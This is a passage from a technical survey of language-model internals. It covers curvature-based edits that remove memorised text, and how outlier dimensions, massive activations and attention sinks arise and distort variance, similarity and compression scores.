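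Accuracy on the more common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, fell by at most a few points, but accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent of its original value.

### The same edit in an image classifier

Merullo and colleagues also trained vision transformers to classify ImageNet images, with 10 percent of the training labels replaced at random. No general rule predicts a random label, so a network can only match these labels by memorising them. The researchers computed $A$ and $G$ from 10,000 training images and edited the first and last MLP blocks, keeping 75 percent of the total curvature.

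After the edit, the network gave the false label for 3.5 percent of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. A network trained without false labels reached 77.2 percent, so the edit recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the false labels. An SVD edit suppressed the false labels equally well but recovered fewer true ones (58.9 percent) and raised accuracy on new images by less than one point.

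### Why memorised examples look flat on average

Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorised example is usually sharply curved, meaning that small changes to certain weights increase it a lot. It may therefore seem odd to look for memorised content in the flattest directions.

Merullo and colleagues attribute this to averaging. Suppose one direction in weight space matters only to a single memorised example, where its curvature is 1,000, and another matters to every example, with a curvature of 1 on each. Over a million examples, the memorised direction has an average curvature of 0.001 and the shared one has an average of 1. An edit that removes the directions with the lowest average curvature first will delete the memorised one before the shared one, even though its curvature is a thousand times higher on the example that uses it.

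This is the $pa^2$ rule with $p$ equal to one in a million. The sharp directions of individual examples become small in the average because their squared contributions are divided by the number of examples. Merullo and colleagues describe these directions as largely cancelling, but squared quantities cannot cancel. K-FAC can shrink them further because it can multiply by the firing rate twice. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, describes the deleted directions as rarely activated, a description that also fits uncommon facts.

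Measurements of activations support this account, though the differences are moderate. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorised passages activated the lowest-ranked half of the eigenvectors 23 percent more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26 percent more strongly. Memorised and ordinary text therefore use many of the same directions, in different proportions. The same measurement roughly predicted which tasks the edit would harm. In the edited layers, memorised text activated the low-ranked directions about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions did, and the edit barely affected performance on OpenBookQA.

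### Was low curvature the reason?

The experiment suggests that rarely used mechanisms lie in directions with small second moments, and that the directions with large second moments carry most general ability. The second conclusion needs care because the edit left 29 of the 32 layers and all of the attention weights untouched. Logical reasoning may have survived because it depends little on the three edited blocks. The activation measurements make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out.

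On the 7B model, an SVD edit, which used no data, suppressed recitation about as well as the K-FAC edit, at a slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a trained matrix may have its largest components along the directions its inputs use most, in which case SVD and K-FAC would delete similar things, but they did not test this directly. K-FAC did better on images and on a one-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7 percent of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6 percent after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues reported the task benchmarks only for K-FAC and BalancedSubnet, so it remains unclear whether an SVD edit would also spare logic and damage arithmetic.

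The evidence on rare facts is also indirect. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model had learned a linear representation of each one, not by counting how often each fact appeared in the training data. The two measures are only roughly related. Relations also differ in other ways, since chief executives change while a country's largest city usually stays the same. A few sample outputs fit the frequency explanation. The edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but no longer produced the line after "Double, double toil and trouble" in *Macbeth*.

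The loss of arithmetic is the hardest result to explain by rarity, since numbers and sums are common in text. The model may do arithmetic with many narrow mechanisms, each for a particular range of numbers, so that each is rarely used even though arithmetic is common. Merullo and colleagues also consider that the model may have memorised answers, and they acknowledge that low-curvature directions might hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms.

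Arithmetic may also be unusually fragile, because one wrong digit makes an answer wrong. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing whole layers reduced average accuracy on simple arithmetic from 72.5 to 29 percent, though this is a much cruder intervention than removing weight directions. A large loss in arithmetic accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the mechanisms behind it are rarely used.

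### Tests with the exact Fisher matrix

K-FAC's approximation errors might have produced the separation between memorised and general directions. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) avoided these errors in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* by using networks small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay along the top eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix.

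In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real images, but the network gave the learned label to fewer than 30 percent of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as the number of eigenvectors increased, so no cutoff separated them. The effect depends on the layer but not on K-FAC's factorisation.

The result also depends on which data the Fisher matrix is averaged over. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10 percent of the real images false labels. When they computed the Fisher matrix only from correctly labelled images, the top eigenvectors across the whole network favoured the true labels. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation survived only in some layers and not across the whole network. This agrees with the averaging explanation, because at a tenth of the data the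 mislabelled images were common enough to affect the average. The problem is probably smaller in a random sample of web text, where any one memorised passage makes up a tiny fraction of the data.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Bernstein and colleagues measured how much each image contributed to the curvature along each eigenvector of the first layer. As expected, real images contributed most along the top eigenvectors and noise images along the bottom ones. But the ratio of the mislabelled images' contribution to that of the correctly labelled ones was the same from the top eigenvectors to the bottom.

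They also deleted the nine sharpest directions of a single image's Fisher matrix. If each memorised example had its own directions, this would affect only that image. That was nearly true for mislabelled images, where the network kept 99.8 percent of the other false labels. But deleting the directions of one noise image reduced accuracy across the noise images from 100 to 75.6 percent, while accuracy on the real training images stayed at 100. The noise images seem to share a mechanism that the network does not need for real images. Its average curvature would be low because noise images make up only about 1 percent of the data.

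Bernstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in small transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained few distinct rules, the models first learned to infer new rules and later memorised the training rules. Keeping only the top eigenvectors of one MLP block restored about half of the lost ability to handle new rules. Doing the same in any other part of the network worsened performance on both training and new rules.

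### Weak but useful features

Low curvature does not distinguish a memorised error from a useful mechanism that few inputs need. Bernstein and colleagues show this with a linear model whose inputs contain $r$ informative features and $d$ random "barcode" features of variance 1. The barcodes have no relation to the true labels, but in a finite training set they happen to correlate with labelling errors, so the fitted model uses them to memorise those errors. If the barcode directions are known exactly, deleting them after training reduces the expected squared error on new data by

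$$\Delta R = V\,\frac{d}{n - r - d - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $V$ is the total variance of the label noise.

In practice, an editor has to find the directions from the eigenvectors of the data. An informative feature then stands out from the barcodes only if its variance exceeds

$$1 + \sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}} ,$$

which is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold again. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 490 barcodes, the threshold is about 1.70. An informative feature with variance 1.5 is stronger than any barcode, but its direction blends into theirs, and deleting the low end removes part of it too. When few labels are wrong, the best choice in this model is to delete nothing. When many are wrong, an intermediate cutoff is best, because the memorised errors it removes outweigh the useful information it loses.

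A direction's curvature also does not identify the mechanism it belongs to. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated Goodfire experiment, Mayner grouped the weight components of 20 small networks with known mechanisms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, grouping components by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, and grouping them by whether they mattered on the same inputs scored 0.99. K-FAC did better on a separate artificial benchmark, where it scored 0.31 and the other method scored at chance.

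### Writing into the flat directions

Several methods use the same ranking to decide where a model can safely change. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines factual edits to directions that K-FAC rates as low-curvature, to preserve the model's existing abilities. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model separately for several tasks and adds the weight changes together. A K-FAC penalty computed from the other tasks limits interference and gave state-of-the-art results. Separate matrices for each task would keep a small task from being diluted in a large average, but the penalty weights each task by the size of its dataset, so small tasks are still diluted.

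If uncommon facts and exact arithmetic do depend on low-curvature directions, methods that use those directions protect these abilities least. *CurvDelta* (2026), which uses low-curvature directions for both learning and unlearning, gives an approximate upper limit on the average damage to existing abilities, but performance on a few rare inputs could still drop sharply.

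## Outlier dimensions and massive activations: what they are and how they arise

Averages of squares give little weight to rare features but enormous weight to extreme values. Language models contain two kinds of extreme value. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the activation vector that is unusually large on many tokens. A massive activation is a single value, thousands of times the typical size, found in a few coordinates on a few tokens. A massive activation barely changes from one text to the next, so it carries almost no information about the input, although its size and frequency alone could make it look like a very strong rare feature.

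### Outlier dimensions

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found two outlier dimensions among the 768 coordinates of BERT-base, an early language model that fills in missing words. Up to 95 percent of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in such coordinates. The large values came from the normalisation step at the end of each layer, which multiplies every coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In the outlier dimensions, the scale and offset were both far from the average in at least half of the layers.

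In RoBERTa, a related model, setting 48 of these parameters to zero raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random parameters of the same type left it at 2.00. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both outlier dimensions in BERT-base after fine-tuning it for a task, scores fell by as much as 44 points. Disabling the dimensions before fine-tuning lowered no score by more than 3 points, so the network could learn to work without them. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data and to attention that focuses on special tokens.

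Outlier dimensions became a practical problem when engineers tried to store the activations of larger models in 8 bits. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers et al., 2022) counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and on at least 6 percent of tokens. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters, outliers affected every layer and 75 percent of token positions. A single sequence contained about 150,000 outlier values, concentrated in six coordinates.

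The simplest 8-bit method rescales a set of numbers so that the largest has magnitude 127, then rounds each to the nearest whole number. If the largest magnitude rises from 3 to 60, the gap between rounding steps grows from 0.024 to 0.47, and every number with magnitude below about 0.24 becomes zero. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this method raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Dettmers and colleagues restored it to 12.45 by keeping the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the other 99.9 percent of values in 8. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero made perplexity 600 to 1,000 percent worse.

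### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, described values that are much larger and much rarer. They called a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In each model, massive activations always appear in the same few coordinates:

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
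|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token, punctuation, words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA-2-70B, some activation values exceeded 15,000. Sun, Chen and colleagues also used Dettmers and colleagues' criteria to identify 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations. Later papers do not always distinguish between the two phenomena.

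To learn what massive activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual. They either set them to zero or replaced each with its average over 100 texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Change | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-13B perplexity | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy |
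|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The models therefore depend on the massive activations being present, but not on the small differences in their values between texts. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as biases, constants that a network adds whatever the input.

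### Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations usually also receive a lot of attention. Each attention head compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the weight but carries little meaning.

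*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) shows that models rely on these tokens when they process long streams of text with limited memory. A standard model with 160 million parameters needed to keep several initial tokens in memory for its perplexity to remain stable. A model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample needed to keep only that token.

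Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B first appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 onwards, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them, so these tokens act as sinks. Their value vectors make almost the same contribution to every later token, and this contribution is similar across texts. The attention block thus adds a nearly constant vector, although the architecture has no explicit parameter for one.

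### How a massive activation forms and becomes a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this process through LLaMA and Qwen models. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block. Each block takes a normalised copy of the token's activation as input and adds its output to the unnormalised activation. This running total is called the residual stream.

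The massive values usually come from one or two early MLP blocks. If $\tilde x$ is the normalised activation, the block computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If it changes little, the output is a product of two linear functions of $\tilde x$, so it grows with the square of the input. For the few coordinates $k$ that develop massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output is approximately

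$$\lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde x)^2,$$

where $s$ is a direction of length one and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant. These coordinates have almost the same $s$, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed ratios. The normalised activation has length 64 in a model with 4,096 dimensions. A token whose cosine similarity with $s$ is 0.9 would therefore produce an output of about $3{,}300\,\lambda_k$, while a token pointing in a random direction would typically produce about $\lambda_k$.

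The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map brings its activation close to $s$. In seven models, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks attend mainly to themselves in the early layers, so the attention block affects them in much the same way.

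The residual stream then carries the massive values through the middle of the network. Later blocks add to the same coordinates, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Before each attention block, normalisation turns these activations into a nearly constant vector. Leaving aside its learned scale, this step rescales $x$ to a fixed length:

$$\tilde x = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

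Suppose two of the 4,096 coordinates are 2,600 and 1,500 and the others are about 0.2. The length is about 3,000, so normalisation multiplies everything by 0.021. The two large values become 55 and 32, and the others become about 0.004. The small values that distinguished this token from other tokens with massive activations have almost disappeared, and the tokens' normalised activations have cosine similarities close to 1.

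A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the softmax gives the token with the constant key most of the weight, making it a sink. No sink forms in heads where the queries lie closer to ordinary keys. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks remove the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In LLaMA-2-7B, this happens in the second-to-last layer.

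An experiment on speech recognition supports the role of direction. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA models to transcribe speech from sound and video. During fine-tuning, some tokens in the middle of the input became sinks, with massive activations in the same coordinates as the first token. When they rotated an ordinary token's activation to point in the first token's direction, without changing its length, that token developed massive activations and became a sink. Rotating a sink's activation towards that of an ordinary token removed its massive activations, and it stopped being a sink.

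### Where the explanations disagree

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, attribute massive activations to one layer in each model, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. They emphasise the learned scale of the normalisation step before the MLP block, which amplifies the first token far more than the others at that layer. When they removed this normalisation in Qwen3-4B, massive activations still formed but were much smaller. When they removed the MLP block instead, large values appeared but faded in deeper layers. They also found that massive activations return in the last two layers, but they do not explain why.

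This differs only slightly from the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who found one responsible block in some models and two in others. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) challenges their account more seriously by testing the assumption that the SiLU function leaves its input almost unchanged. On the first token, the vectors before and after SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B, the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used for their derivation. But the similarity was only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where SiLU also removed more than 80 percent of the vector's length. Mao and colleagues judged that the assumption roughly holds in only one of their six models.

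They found that a single coordinate of the MLP block's input controls whether massive activations form. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token, where every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude, and between about −0.8 and 1.0 on the other tokens. If coordinate $i$ has a very large positive value $t$, the output is approximately

$$t^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,w_j ,$$

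where $G$ and $U$ are the gate and up matrices and $w_j$ is column $j$ of the down matrix. SiLU removes the terms with negative gate weights, so this formula does not require it to leave the whole vector unchanged. For coordinate 894, one column accounts for nearly the entire sum, and that column already has the pattern of the massive activations. In some models the controlling coordinate has to be large and negative instead.

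To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors and moved the largest number to coordinate 894. This produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not. They then ran the model on ten sentences and changed coordinate 894 on the first token only. When they lowered it from 8.8 to −7.5 or below, the massive activations vanished and the share of attention on the first token in the next layer fell from 89 to about 46 percent. Some of the remaining attention is unavoidable because early tokens have few others to attend to. Even if attention were spread evenly, the first token of a ten-token sentence would receive 29 percent.

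The two explanations may be compatible, because if the trigger direction $s$ lies mostly along one coordinate, a large value in that coordinate is the same as close alignment with $s$. However, neither explanation covers every way massive activations can arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models whose MLP blocks were linear, and others with only attention blocks. Both kinds developed values above 600, which built up gradually over several layers. A gated MLP block makes massive activations larger and their appearance more sudden, but they can arise without one.

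The link to attention sinks also varies between architectures. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in LLaMA. Clamping the three most extreme coordinates had a precise effect on attention in LLaMA-3-8B, but GPT-2 and Pythia seemed to produce the sink in another way. The experiment used only eight sequences and clamped just those three coordinates. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) describes a model with a strong sink at the first token and much smaller activations there, so sinks do not require massive activations.

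### Training models without them

The strongest evidence that the two phenomena can be separated comes from training experiments. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average.

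| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but normalise only queries and keys at the attention input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each head that depends on the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
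| Add a gate to each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Train without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Train only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation reduced the massive activations by a factor of seven or more and left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions with long contexts reduced the number of sinks, but the largest activation grew tenfold. Neither change worsened perplexity.

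A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned number. If that number depends on the current activation, the network can turn down the head when its output isn't useful. Attention weights must add up to 1, so without a gate, the network can instead keep the head's output nearly constant by placing the weights on a token with a constant value vector. That would explain why input-dependent gates removed most of the sinks and fixed gates did not.

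Gates have had mixed results elsewhere. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating reduced both attention sinks and massive activations in Pythia-410M. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), models with 124 million parameters and only a gate kept a sink on the first token, but the sink moved when they also had a phantom key, an extra key that belongs to no token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received 30 percent of the attention. The effect on sinks seems to depend on where the gate is and what else the model contains, while the reduction in massive activations is more consistent.

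An explicit attention bias also prevents massive activations, at least in a small model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, the model developed none and performed as well as the standard version. A version with a dedicated sink token still developed massive activations.

Models that have already learned to use massive activations are harder to change. When Shi, Wang and colleagues added gates to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, it scored 49.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 53.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. They also tried a milder change. Before each attention block after the massive activations appear, they zeroed 10 percent of the first token's coordinates, choosing those with the largest normalisation weights. This weakened the sink without removing it and raised the average score on five tests from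 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing all of the token's coordinates lowered the average to 37.9. They concluded that sinks are useful but too rigid, although the small gain is weak evidence that they are too rigid.

Removing only the sinks that arise during fine-tuning can help more. Anand and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between the first token's activation and those of other tokens. The penalty reduced the model's word error rate from 45.2 to 34.1 percent when it read lips from heavily compressed video, but made almost no difference when there was little compression.

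### What massive activations are for

The intervention results show that a trained model uses massive activations as constants, and much of their effect comes through attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that attention sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant ones. This fits their finding that sinks mostly disappear when training includes only predictions with long contexts. Their suggestion does not explain why the activations need to be so large, since the same experiment made the activations even larger.

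Massive activations may arise during training because they keep gradients small at sinks. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so the gradients from them accumulate there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the overall size of the token's activation, so a larger activation keeps the accumulated gradient small. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this relationship by deleting large coordinates one at a time. The product of the gradient's length and the activation's overall size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95, as the explanation predicts. They also cite an experiment in which weakening the gradients through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

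The size of the whole activation mattered in these tests, and its largest coordinate had no special role. However, McClendon and colleagues ran their controlled comparisons on a model with only 51 million parameters, where the largest value is not yet much larger than the next few. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

The eventual size also depends on weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters that produce these values. In the models McClendon and colleagues trained, the peak was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so four times as much decay would halve the peak. The choice of coordinates seems arbitrary, since three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their three largest. In the version whose training they followed closely,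 the three leading coordinates were settled after about 4,000 of the 143,000 steps.

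## How extreme activations distort covariance, similarity and importance scores

The $pa^2$ rule gives a rare feature very little weight but a massive activation a lot. Suppose a coordinate normally has variance 1 but takes the value 1,000 on one token in 1,000. Those tokens add $0.001 \times 1{,}000^2 = 1{,}000$ to its average square, so 0.1 percent of the tokens supply 99.9 percent of the total. The earlier feature with amplitude 10 and a firing rate of one in 100,000 added only 0.001, so the massive activation gets a million times as much weight, even though it is nearly the same in every text.

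Activations in real models are just as lopsided. The two largest values in LLaMA-2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, give their token's activation vector a squared length of about 9.3 million. If the values on other tokens are Gaussian with a median magnitude of 0.2, an ordinary token's vector has a squared length of about 360. In a 128-token text, one token with those two large values then accounts for 99.5 percent of the total squared length.

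### Principal components and effective rank

The first principal component points almost exactly towards the tokens with massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In Pythia-160M, its share was 5 percent at the embedding, 93 percent at layer 3 and 6 percent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed at about 5 percent or less throughout.

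Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long activation must have this effect. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the activations for one text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation, $R$ the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value of $X$ then satisfies

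$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R .$$

The right-hand side is the total squared length along the first token's direction, and $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such total along any direction.

The same token distorts effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the activations use. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares $\sigma_j^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$. In the LLaMA-2-7B example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' bound limits the effective rank to about 1.06, even if the other 127 activations are at right angles to one another.

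Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret low entropy in the middle layers as a sign that the model is compressing its representations. When they removed the first MLP block's output for the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This confirms that massive activations cause the drop, but we can infer little about the other tokens from the entropy of the whole matrix. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, the first principal component's share of the variance fell from 96.6 to 2.9 percent, so the remaining activations were spread over many directions.

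The choice of tokens may also explain a disagreement between studies. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that one or two components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in models with massive activations, while other models need hundreds. It places Llama-3-8B in the second group, with no activation above about 40, possibly because the study's sample did not include the first token.

### Explained variance

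Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by the share of variance it reconstructs. If the first principal component holds 99 percent of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30 percent of the remaining variance still explains 99.7 percent of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, yet missed 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component.

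The score can also make a useful SAE look worthless. One published SAE for Qwen3-8B explained about −2 percent of the variance, so it did slightly worse than always guessing the average activation. After Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8 percent of tokens with the largest activation norms, it explained 76 percent. The SAE's developers had excluded such tokens from its training data. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, the few tokens that *Deep Latents, Long Memory* leaves out accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error.

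Massive activations can also determine which SAE features seem most important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause seems to be that an SAE can build the dominant direction from several features that each point partly along it, if their other components cancel. Different training runs produce different combinations. Deleting one feature breaks the cancellation, which harms the model's predictions. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the components outside the dominant direction, and this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage. The features selected by the ranking therefore mattered mainly because of how that SAE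 happened to divide up one direction.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so a few large coordinates can control it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet in *All Bark and No Bite*, three years before Sun, Chen and colleagues described massive activations. They calculated each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity between random tokens and found that one to three coordinates often dominated. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6 percent of the average.

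In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If two tokens both have the value 180 at that coordinate, their cosine similarity is about 0.99, even if their other 767 coordinates are unrelated.

The same coordinates determined which pairs of tokens looked more similar. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the old ones. After they removed three from GPT-2's final layer, the figure was 23 percent. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed either model's predictions. This mismatch between the coordinates' effect on similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, where Kovaleva and colleagues had found that disabling outlier dimensions could seriously harm the model's performance.

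Timkey and van Schijndel also noticed that in most layers of GPT-2, any two tokens at the start of a text had a similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Research on massive activations later attributed this to a nearly constant vector.

### Importance scores

Methods for compressing networks often judge a weight by the size of the activations that it multiplies. Wanda, a pruning method that *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes, gives the weight from input $k$ to output $j$ the score

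$$|W_{jk}|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t x_{tk}^2},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens $t$ in a small calibration sample. A few very large inputs can dominate this sum.

Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, shows that two standard quantisation methods rely on similar averages. AWQ uses the average square of each input, and GPTQ uses the whole second-moment matrix $A$. Neither includes the gradient $g$ at the layer's output. Leaving it out changes an input's score by the covariance

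$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 x_k^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_k^2\big] = \operatorname{Cov}\big(\lVert g\rVert^2,\, x_k^2\big).$$

Xu argues that sink tokens have huge activations and almost no gradient, which makes this covariance negative and makes scores that leave out gradients too high. In simulations where gradients varied strongly between tokens, Xu identified 38.9 percent of the most sensitive tenth of inputs from activation size alone, and over 99 percent after including the gradient. But Xu did not test a real model, and half of the simulated inputs were active mainly on tokens with large gradients, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

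Normalisation also limits the distortion, because many weight matrices take normalised activations as input. In the previous section's example, normalisation reduced a massive value of 2,600 to 55. A single value of 55 in a 128-token text adds about 24 to the coordinate's mean square, which would otherwise be about 1. In a 2,048-token text, it adds only 1.5.

A high score for these inputs isn't necessarily a mistake, since LLaMA-2 fails completely without its massive activations. But the score doesn't distinguish inputs that supply a constant from those that carry information about the text. A simple way to reduce the influence of sink tokens is to multiply each token's activation by the length of its gradient before computing the score. *OBC-Prune* (2026) rescales tokens similarly, but chooses the weights according to whether a reasoning step led to a right or wrong answer.

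Compression errors can be concentrated in a few inputs that weight statistics don't identify. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) uses a quadratic formula to predict the damage from quantisation. In a model with 32 billion parameters, it traces a failure of the formula's diagonal version to two inputs of one weight matrix. Their rounding errors aligned with the gradient, and none of the paper's weight statistics identified these inputs.

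### Estimates that depend on a few tokens

Heavy tails also make second moments hard to estimate. For a coordinate with mean zero and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $N$ independent tokens is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa + 2}{N}} .$$

For the coordinate that takes the value 1,000 on one token in 1,000, $\kappa$ is about 995, so the same accuracy needs about 500 times as many tokens as for a Gaussian. A sample of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of containing no massive activations, which gives an estimated average square of about 1, and a 37 percent chance of containing exactly one, which gives about 1,001. With two or more, the estimate is at least about 2,000.

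Xu derived a bound on this error that holds for all coordinates at once and depends on the ratio of the largest to the average squared value. For 4,096 coordinates and a ratio of 1,000, about 2.6 million tokens are enough to estimate every coordinate's average squared value to within 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence, though fewer might be enough in practice.

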